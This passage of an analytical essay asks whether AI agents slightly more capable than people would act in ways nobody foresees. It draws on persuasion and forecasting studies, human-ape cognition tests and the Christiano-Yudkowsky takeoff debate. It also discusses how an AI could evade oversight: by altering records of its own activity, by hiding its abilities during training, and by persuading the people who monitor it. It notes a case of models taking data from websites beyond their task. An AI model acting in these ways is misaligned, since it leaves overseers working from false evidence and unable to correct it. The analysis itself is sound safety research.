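Some of the weak results come from tasks that look easier. Skillprint, which runs a platform for evaluating people and AI together, tested human teams and AI teams on a game in which teammates tied by a virtual rope have to get past obstacles. Its press release *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports that human teams won 84 per cent of their games and AI teams won 14 per cent. The AI models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest that autumn. Human teams played only 25 games, against 800 for AI teams, but a team with a 14 per cent chance of winning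 each game would almost never win 21 out of 25.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Skillprint attributes it to poor communication and coordination, and the AI teams did get worse as they grew from two members to four. But other factors may have contributed, since players also had to steer their characters and a bigger team has more members who can fall.

Chatbots have scored about as well as the average human at fantasy football, in which people pick a virtual squad and earn points from what the real players do. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (Reuters, 2026) reports on seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions. Over the first eight weeks of the season they averaged 499 points. The average human scored 502, and the top 1,000 scored about 75 more than that. The chatbots swapped players as sparingly as the best managers, but they chose worse captains, whose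 points count double. Staff usually entered the chatbots' decisions, so trouble using the website does not explain the scores. Seven teams over eight weeks is a small sample, so luck could account for a good part of the difference.

### How badly people predict an uneven profile

A novice can be sure that a chess engine will win because the engine is strong in nearly every position. It is harder to be confident that a language model will complete a task, because its success on one task may be weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

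In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than a control group and worked 25.1 per cent faster. The quality of their work was more than 40 per cent higher, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Field Experimental Evidence of the Effects of AI on Knowledge Worker Productivity*.

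The researchers also set one task chosen because the AI would give a wrong but convincing answer. Consultants without AI got it right 84 per cent of the time and consultants with AI only 60 to 70 per cent, according to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters. Relying on an AI's answer means predicting that it is right, and many consultants predicted wrongly in their own field. The experimenters also had trouble predicting the AI, since they found it hard to design a task that it would fail and people would reliably pass. The size of the drop is weak evidence about AI failures in general, because an obviously wrong answer would mislead fewer people.

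Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. People did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues trained a program to look for pairs that would change their minds. People revised in consistent ways, which made their beliefs about the models fairly predictable.

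They measure a model f by its accuracy on the questions people choose to give it:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h is the share of use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A model that can do strictly more may score lower on this measure. In one example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user who sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with all three subjects.

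Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers out of 100. The stronger model gets 200 right out of 300. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c, the weaker model is worth 100 to this user and the stronger one 200 − 100c, so the stronger model is worse whenever a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but the largest ones did worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident about them after seeing very little.

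Respondents saw a single answer from a model that the survey did not name, whereas somebody who works with one model every day should learn its weak spots. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested and fail on fewer questions of this sort. But a user who had watched GPT-6 Astra solve hard problems would probably not have guessed that its team would repeatedly fall off a virtual ledge.

### Three questions about an ability

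A pocket calculator is far ahead of people at arithmetic, and nobody worries about its strategy. Some abilities clearly matter more than others, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list of those that matter in *Superintelligence* (2014). It had six entries: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Bostrom wanted to know which abilities would let a machine gain power over the world. An ability can give an agent power without making it hard to predict, so three narrower questions are more useful here:

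- Is the domain rich for the predictor?
- Does skill in it open options in other domains?
- Does it act on the predictor's own judgment?

Mathematics is as rich as any domain, since people have worked on some of its problems for over a century without solving them. A system that proves one of these results has found a proof its readers could not foresee. But a proof is only text, and readers who could never have found it can still check it, though perhaps slowly. Outside mathematics, a system that only writes proofs is as easy to contain as a chess engine is off the board. The mathematics behind encryption is an exception, because a quick method for breaking a common cipher would let its owner read other people's messages. Mathematical skill has little direct effect on the predictor's judgment, unless a wrong proof convinces the people who check it.

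Software is also a rich domain, and people still find new flaws in the Chrome browser after engineers and attackers have studied it for years. Unlike a proof, such a flaw gives its finder access to a machine and to whatever that machine can do, such as sending messages or making payments. An agent with a narrow task could use this access to act far outside that task, as in the invented case of the tic-tac-toe player that reaches the internet. thezvi notes a milder real case, in which OpenAI's models took data from various websites.

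Most intruders want passwords and a way back in, so someone who cannot predict which flaw an intruder will use can still predict some of what the intruder will do next. Skill at hacking therefore makes an agent's methods hard to predict, but its immediate aims much less so. Hacking affects the predictor's judgment only indirectly, by changing the evidence available. If an agent could alter the records of its own activity, the people watching it would be working from false evidence, even if their reasoning was sound.

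### The case for a ceiling

The remaining abilities to test are persuasion, forecasting and long-range planning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines can gain little advantage over people in the first two. They think people fall far short of what is possible in only a few real-world tasks, mostly ones where speed matters, such as chess. In other tasks, they argue, "irreducible error" is high, meaning that chance limits what anyone can achieve, and trained people are already close to that limit.

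Narayanan and Kapoor then predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that these predictions need careful wording, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience.

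If they are right, the curve relating general ability to skill flattens near the level of the best humans, as it seemed to for the debaters in Engels and colleagues' experiments. Even a far more intelligent system would then have almost no lead in these two domains, and the copying argument would not rule out a skilled human predicting it well there.

### Persuasion against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people with proven skill and good reasons to try hard. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, without knowing which, and rated it again. The table compares the change in participants' ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

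| Human persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's effect was 13.9 points, while the highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9. Trained humans therefore fell some way short of what a persuader can achieve in this setting.

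The source of the advantage matters for prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to persuade by supplying information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

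An expert could therefore have described the AI's strategy beforehand. During their coaching, the debaters could read its instructions, talk to it, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made 54 per cent more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The World held Carlsen to a draw without foreseeing his moves. The AI's superhuman ability produced very few surprises for these debaters, who could look up its moves but still could not match them.

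The AI's persuasiveness may have been more surprising to the people it persuaded. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to various groups of humans. If all the opponents who talked to the AI had expected to keep their view, almost half would have been wrong. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Of all the abilities considered here, persuasion acts most directly on the predictor's judgment, so someone monitoring an AI might know exactly how it argues and still be persuaded.

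### Whether the ceiling on persuasion holds

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interests, and people give up nothing by stating a new opinion in a survey. The fourth experiment was a closer test of the prediction. Participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

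Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this sort of evidence. In an earlier study, people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so a small gift doesn't show that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 gift, so their prediction about self-interest remains untested.

Their reason for it has held up less well. They thought that trained humans were near the limit and that speed was irrelevant in most areas, but speed accounted for nearly all of the difference in these conversations. They still have a reply, because the platform stopped human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited, and each worked alone. A team with a bank of prepared paragraphs, which would surely count as a simple tool, might have closed much of the gap. The AI would also have to talk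 at a human pace in a spoken conversation.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift. This fading would seriously limit an agent that needs lasting supporters, but not one that needs only a single irreversible decision on the day. However, there is no evidence yet that an AI can obtain such a decision more often than a skilled human when it requires a large sacrifice.

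### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets teams of AI programs against its professional human forecasters on the same questions. The AI team's average score relative to the humans, where zero means equal performance, was

- −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024;
- −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025;
- −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

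Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the humans' lead over a team of the ten best AI programs was far too small to be statistically significant, but people took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, so adding weaker programs made the forecasts much worse.

AI and human forecasters have also performed similarly in other tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and comparing them with newer systems relied on statistical extrapolation. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second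 and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and mentions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has been working with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has the opposite interest. It objects in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. If today's top systems do something similar, their parity with humans comes partly from human forecasts.

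*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. For forecasting this seems premature. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and the tournaments mostly show a tie. But there would also be a brief tie if AI were on its way to overtaking humans, and the change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish a lasting tie from a temporary one.

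### How much room is left above the best forecasters

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at forecasting at about 70 per cent. He is answering the computer scientist Daniel Reeves, who expects a plateau. In 2010, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and film takings. Alexander replies that sports games are hard to predict because leagues deliberately match their teams evenly. On mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did on sport.

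He then makes three rough guesses at the ceiling, by analogy with past advances in forecasting and with the lead of chess engines over people. If a market of skilled forecasters gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event happens, he guesses that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. These numbers depend entirely on the choice of analogy.

Four points sounds trivial, but the average conceals bolder disagreements. Imagine a calibrated forecaster who looks at many questions on which the market says 50 per cent, and answers 64 per cent on half of them and 36 per cent on the rest. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the first half, so the average forecast for them is

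0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36 ≈ 54 per cent

Even at the lowest of Alexander's ceilings, the AI could differ from the market by about 14 points on a typical question. At the highest, it would give probabilities like 75% or 25%. An agent that acted on such forecasts would often do things that well-informed people thought were mistakes, and it would usually turn out to be right. People could foresee more of its behaviour if it published its probabilities.

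Forecasting skill opens up other options mainly by making money. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a founder of Preseen turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is one of the best returns in the market's history, so it is a poor guide to what others can expect. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. Hedge funds have been among the quickest to buy such forecasts, and Mantic, a third company, has worked for the British government.

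Skill at forecasting also gives a system some influence over whoever is trying to predict it, because people who buy its forecasts replace part of their own judgment with the system's. Persuasion gives it more influence, since customers can compare a series of forecasts with what happened.

### From forecasting to long-range planning

AI systems' forecasting skill is uneven. Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, but a planner needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they did one thing or another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Scott Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions a year later,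 and expected them to improve gradually.

Long-range planning is rich in nearly every setting, because a plan depends on how other people respond to it. It opens options elsewhere by determining which of its other abilities an agent uses, and when. It need not affect the predictor's judgment, though a plan may include steps that do. By these questions, it matters more than any other ability on Bostrom's list, but it also has the least evidence. The chatbots' fantasy football teams, a modest test of planning, finished level with the average human. In the rope game, teams of two people and one AI did better when a human directed the strategy.

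An agent with superhuman skills and ordinary planning would be surprising in its individual steps. It might find a browser flaw that nobody else had seen, then use it roughly as a competent person would. A predictor could foresee much of its plan by asking what they would do with the same skill. This method fails if the skill is so unfamiliar that the predictor cannot think of uses for it, and it will become less useful as AI planning improves. The AI forecasters on Metaculus went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in roughly a year, so an average planning result in November 2026 may not hold a year later.

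## Whether a small difference in ability can produce strategies nobody foresees

On the most extreme version of the threshold reading, even a modest advantage stops a predictor from guessing an agent's plan by asking what they would do with its skills. The slightly more capable agent gains a class of strategies that the predictor has not thought of, and switches to one of them as soon as it works better than the familiar options.

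The argument depends on an agent carrying out only the plan it thinks best. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible plans and the predictor can think of 999 of them. If the missing plan is the best one, the agent will choose it and the predictor will be wrong. If the predictor missed plans at random, this would happen in only one problem in 1,000. The argument therefore requires people to overlook the best plans much more often than ordinary ones.

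Heinz's experiments with chess programs don't show this effect, since the deepest search seldom chose a move that no shallower search had preferred. But all the searches used the same knowledge of chess. Outside board games, one side may know something the other doesn't.

### A plan that rests on an unknown fact

Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run water from a nearby river over its surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good plan unless someone explained the machine or ran it for them. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win with strategies like this, which rely on facts the predictor doesn't know.

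An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, making it hotter than the outdoor air, so it gives off heat outside and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipes, where it evaporates, becomes colder than the room and absorbs heat from the indoor air. Someone who doesn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure would take the sketch for a machine that heats the outdoors.

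A householder could have the right option on a list and still see no merit in it. Suppose the householder sees ten sketches and has to guess which one a visitor from the future would build. If the answer is the air conditioner and the householder gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the log loss is about 10 bits. If someone explains the facts about gases and the householder raises the probability to 1 in 2, the loss falls to 1 bit, although the householder is no cleverer than before.

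The gap in this example is mostly one of knowledge. A thousand years is about forty generations, too few for human brains to have changed much, and the eleventh century had excellent minds, such as Ibn al-Haytham, who studied light by experiment. He might not have recognised the sketch. A child today expects an air conditioner to cool a room because they have felt one do it, though few adults could explain how it works. Standing beside a running machine for a minute would have helped Ibn al-Haytham more than hours of further thought.

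This makes the air conditioner poor evidence that a small advantage in intelligence is enough. The difference in intelligence was close to zero, but one side had a thousand years of other people's discoveries to draw on. The example does show that strong uncontainability can occur between equally intelligent agents.

A more intelligent agent could still learn facts that we don't know, by getting more out of the same experiments or noticing what our existing data imply. How far ahead it would get in a field depends on how much discovery there relies on thought rather than on slow or expensive measurement. People learned how gases behave by building pumps and thermometers as well as by reasoning, and a cleverer person without those instruments might not have got much further.

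The number of useful facts left to find also matters. There are probably plenty, since every earlier generation lacked facts that later ones used, and ours is unlikely to be the first to have them all. But we can't infer from this how many of those facts a slightly abler agent would find before we do. There is at least weak evidence of limits in physics. If faster-than-light travel were possible, for example, it would be harder to explain why we have seen no visitors from other stars.

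Surprises are more likely in human psychology, since it is complicated and newly discovered ways to influence people have often surprised them. However, the AI that out-persuaded elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not need any unknown fact about psychology.

### Apes and small children on the same tests

People who expect sudden jumps in AI often cite humans and chimpanzees as a case where a small change in brains made an enormous difference. The two species differ in ability as well as in knowledge, since an eleventh-century householder could learn why an air conditioner works, while a chimpanzee would not understand even after watching one run and hearing it explained.

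Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested how human and ape abilities differ. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The researchers favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills help children acquire other abilities from their culture. If so, there should be an early age at which children are no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already far better at social tasks.

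They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. A human experimenter tested each participant alone for a total of three to five hours over several days.

| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
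| Space, such as tracking a hidden reward | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality, including tool use | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Working out what others see or intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the cultural hypothesis, not the idea of a purely general difference.

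The pattern is less clear than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the children's 38-point lead on the social tasks comes from copying, which each participant attempted only three times. The tie on causality depends on a single task, using a stick to reach a reward, which each participant attempted once. In that task, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded and 23 per cent of the children did. On the other three causality tasks, such as inferring from a noise which cup holds the reward, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63 per cent.

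Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on these tasks and suggested that humans may instead be special in their ability to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a difference in general intelligence than the explanation they preferred.

The children's age also affects how much the tie on physical tasks can show. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as reporting that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. Someone who believes in a general difference in ability could reply that children's social skills mature earlier than their other skills.

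It is also unclear whether the tests can detect a general difference. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes, scored largely like apes on the tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. If the tasks cannot separate a macaque from a chimpanzee, they may also miss a large difference in general ability between a chimpanzee and a child. The children's lead at copying is too large to be explained this way.

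### Threshold and accumulation in human success

Stout and Hecht (2017) describe two kinds of explanation for why human culture is so much richer than that of other animals. "Individual cognition" accounts attribute the difference to greater individual intelligence, which lets people invent more and master harder skills. "Cultural evolution" accounts attribute it to special abilities for faithful social learning, which let knowledge build up without being lost.

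Yudkowsky defends a threshold in individual brains. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued in an essay that very powerful AI will follow slightly weaker AI that already has large effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online conversation, Yudkowsky objects that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world.

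He reasons that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans became capable in many fields at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear plants, with the help of new ways of thinking that required no new biology. He concludes that there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

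Whether this change was small depends on the measure. It may have been slight genetically, but Herrmann and colleagues put human brains at roughly three times the size of great apes' brains. An agent with a brain three times the size of ours would not usually be described as having a modest advantage.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on the abilities that give humans their advantage, so evolution could have gone millions of years without making simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities. Evolution also acts mainly through individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. When the selection pressure shifts, an ability that had barely mattered can improve very quickly. On this view, the jump is much better evidence of what evolution was selecting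 for than of how intelligence responds to steady effort.

According to cultural accounts, small differences between individuals can become large ones between groups. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an online essay that weighs Christiano's argument, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on the importance of copying skills accurately. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to reach the first failure. That is 10 attempts at 90 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy doubles the average life of the skill.

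Under some conditions there is also a true threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that everyone who knows a skill has two learners, and each learner succeeds 49 per cent of the time. Each generation then has 0.98 times as many skilled people as the last. After 200 generations, fewer than 2 per cent of the original number remain, and the skill has practically died out. If learners succeed 51 per cent of the time, the factor is 1.02, and after 200 generations there are about 52 times as many skilled people as at the start.

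Yudkowsky makes a similar point about machines that improve themselves, using a nuclear pile as an analogy. If each neutron leads to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction dies away, but if each leads to 1.001, it grows until something stops it. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and rises by about the same factor in the second.

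The copying example comes closer than brain size or the air conditioner to showing that a small difference in ability can open up new strategies. An observer would notice little difference between a learner at 49 per cent and one at 51. But the two groups took 200 generations to diverge, and someone who kept watching would have seen the skill spread. The measured difference between the species is also large. Children copied 86 per cent of the demonstrated solutions and chimpanzees copied 10 per cent, so humans may have passed any such threshold by a wide margin.

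The historical record partly supports accumulation. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes human ancestors as highly intelligent apes that were already moderately dependent on culture and had become highly dependent on it by the late Pleistocene, the last part of the ice ages. People with modern brains lived as foragers for a very long time before farming began about 10,000 years ago. The same dates can support Yudkowsky, who points out that 10,000 years is very short in evolutionary time. Whether the change was sudden depends on how quickly the observer can learn. Each new tool might have been a small step for a neighbouring human group, which could copy it, but chimpanzees could not copy most of them and so fell further behind with each one.

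*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an online reply to the threshold view, combines the two accounts. It argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew, and that the sharp break came when culture began to accumulate. This fits the comparison with apes fairly well, since humans differ from them by degree in many individual abilities, while there is something like a threshold in the ability to preserve and extend what others have learned. But the evidence comes from living species, and culture has itself shaped human evolution. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns that after some ten thousand generations of evolving with culture, a trait that sets modern humans apart may not be what started the change. Children's talent for copying, for example, might be partly a result of living with culture.

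*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. It also argues that we probably would not have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. An observer far cleverer than the animals may therefore still fail to foresee their strategies. Someone who knew everything about individual apes five million years ago might not have predicted what a group of apes slightly better at copying one another could do.

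### Surprise between equals

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft caught the American fleet unprepared at Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained the surprise without assuming that either side was more able. She wrote that the clues were scattered among several government agencies and nobody at the centre had combined them. Signs that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia obscured some clues, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them.

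Unlike the people who could not have recognised the air conditioner, the Americans were not missing any basic fact. Just over a year earlier, British aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto, so an air attack on a fleet in port was a known option. Of the ways a novice can fail, this was mostly a misranking. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of attending to a few familiar dangers whether or not they are the likely ones.

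Better reasoning might have used the clues, including the absence of one. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, point out that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, like the dog that did nothing in the night in the Sherlock Holmes story, but that people misinterpreted it at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on Hawaii had a probability of 2 per cent, and that silence from the carriers was 95 per cent likely if they were on their way and 30 per cent likely if they were not. After the silence, the probability of an attack is

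0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 6 per cent

An attack is still unlikely, but an alert that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 is worth calling whenever the probability of attack is above 5 per cent. The defenders therefore did not need to predict the attack to have a reason to prepare for it. Blum and Paté-Cornell likewise argue that even low probabilities could have been valuable to decision makers because the possible consequences were so serious.

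Surprise can also favour the side with fewer resources. On 11 September 2001, a few men with little money surprised a country whose intelligence agencies employed many thousands of people. The commission on the attacks cited Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor to draw parallels between the two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

Attackers have an advantage because they choose one place to strike, while defenders have to think about all of them. If a defender can guard one of ten equally valuable bases each night and picks it at random, whichever base the attacker strikes will be unguarded nine times in ten. A far more intelligent attacker can't do better than one who chooses blindly, because the defender's random choice has no pattern to work out. In this situation, the rate of successful surprise does not indicate a gap in ability.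 Similarly, when near-human AI agents do something their makers did not expect, the surprise alone does not show that the agents are more capable than the people watching them.

A surprising move can be very weak evidence that an opponent is stronger. The Maia network trained on 1100-rated chess players failed to guess 48.5 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600 and 54.1 per cent of moves by Master players. Suppose someone who predicts as well as this network thinks an opponent is equally likely to come from either group. Each wrong guess multiplies the odds that the opponent is a Master by 54.1/48.5, or about 1.12, and each correct guess multiplies them by 45.9/51.5, or about 0.89.

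If the opponent really is a Master, the odds would typically take nearly 500 moves, or about a dozen 40-move games, to reach 20 to 1. A large gap would usually show in the results of the games sooner. Ignoring draws, a player has only a 1 in 32 chance of losing five straight games to an equal opponent, so a player who did would have good reason to suspect a stronger one, even after correctly guessing half of the opponent's moves.

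## The argument that early transformative AI will be largely predictable

Some writers expect the first AI systems with very large effects to be only modestly better than people. If they are right, and modest leads seldom produce plans that nobody could foresee, people should be able to foresee most of what those systems do. The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It goes like this:

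1. The first transformative systems will be only somewhat better than human experts.
2. An agent becomes harder to predict gradually as its lead grows.
3. The systems' abilities will be uneven, so people will still be ahead of them at some important tasks.
4. People will also have numbers, time and earlier AI systems on their side.
5. People will therefore be able to anticipate most of what the first transformative systems do.

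The parts of this argument come mainly from Paul Christiano, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They were mostly asking whether people could make such systems safe, which is a different question because a predictable system can still be dangerous.

The idea that predictability falls gradually has the best evidence, at least for single steps. A network trained on weak chess players still guessed 46 per cent of the moves of players rated at least 800 points higher. A modest lead also doesn't require many wrong guesses. By the copying argument, a predictor rated 200 points below its target must lose about 0.26 of a point per game by playing its own guesses instead of the target's moves. If each wrong guess loses 0.05 of a point, about 5 wrong guesses in 40 moves would account for that loss.

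### Large effects from a modest lead

Christiano (2022) gives the main reason for expecting a modest lead in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Christiano thinks AI will transform the world through its speed and low cost well before it understands much of the world better than people do, and while it may still be worse than people in many important ways. For example, a system that writes software exactly as well as a competent programmer, but in minutes and for a few dollars, could upend the software industry. A competent programmer could still have predicted roughly what each program would look like.

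Christiano also expects developers to train early systems on small tasks that give quick feedback, and then to combine the resulting abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. Anyone following such a project could see its plan and intermediate results. Yudkowsky often describes a system that invents nanotechnology and uses it to overpower everyone at once. Christiano replies that by the time any system can do that, other systems will already have killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human technology.

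A system might hide its abilities until it was ready to use them. Christiano thinks training works against this, because developers constantly reward impressive results and a system that holds back earns less. People should therefore see a slightly less capable system before a dangerous one. This seems a good reason to expect few surprises about what systems can do, but a weaker one for what they will do, since a system could show all its abilities in training and still use them differently later.

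Christiano first claimed that AI would also make human work on AI safety obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways. A reader objected that making human work obsolete was a very high bar, and Christiano withdrew the claim. He said that people and AI would have different strengths, so people could still contribute.

The main objection to a modest first stage is that it may not last. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an online discussion of Christiano's essay, includes the argument that progress will be gradual and predictable up to a point, but that it will be difficult to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. On this view, a jump to superintelligence follows unless someone interrupts the process. Christiano does not expect such a jump, but he does expect rapid change. He sees no strong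 technical barrier near human level, and he thinks the world will probably go from feeling large effects of AI to being unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects that any AI able to take control away from people could also do alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) as well as the best human experts. If so, somebody will probably have AI with that ability for some time before any loss of control. His argument doesn't determine whether that time is a week or five years.

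### How long the modest stage might last

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that in 2025 the most advanced model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take expert programmers 1 hour and 10 minutes. Newer models can do longer tasks. The paper also reports that AI was generating half of the new code at Google. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will use AI very widely while it is still much worse than they are at long projects.

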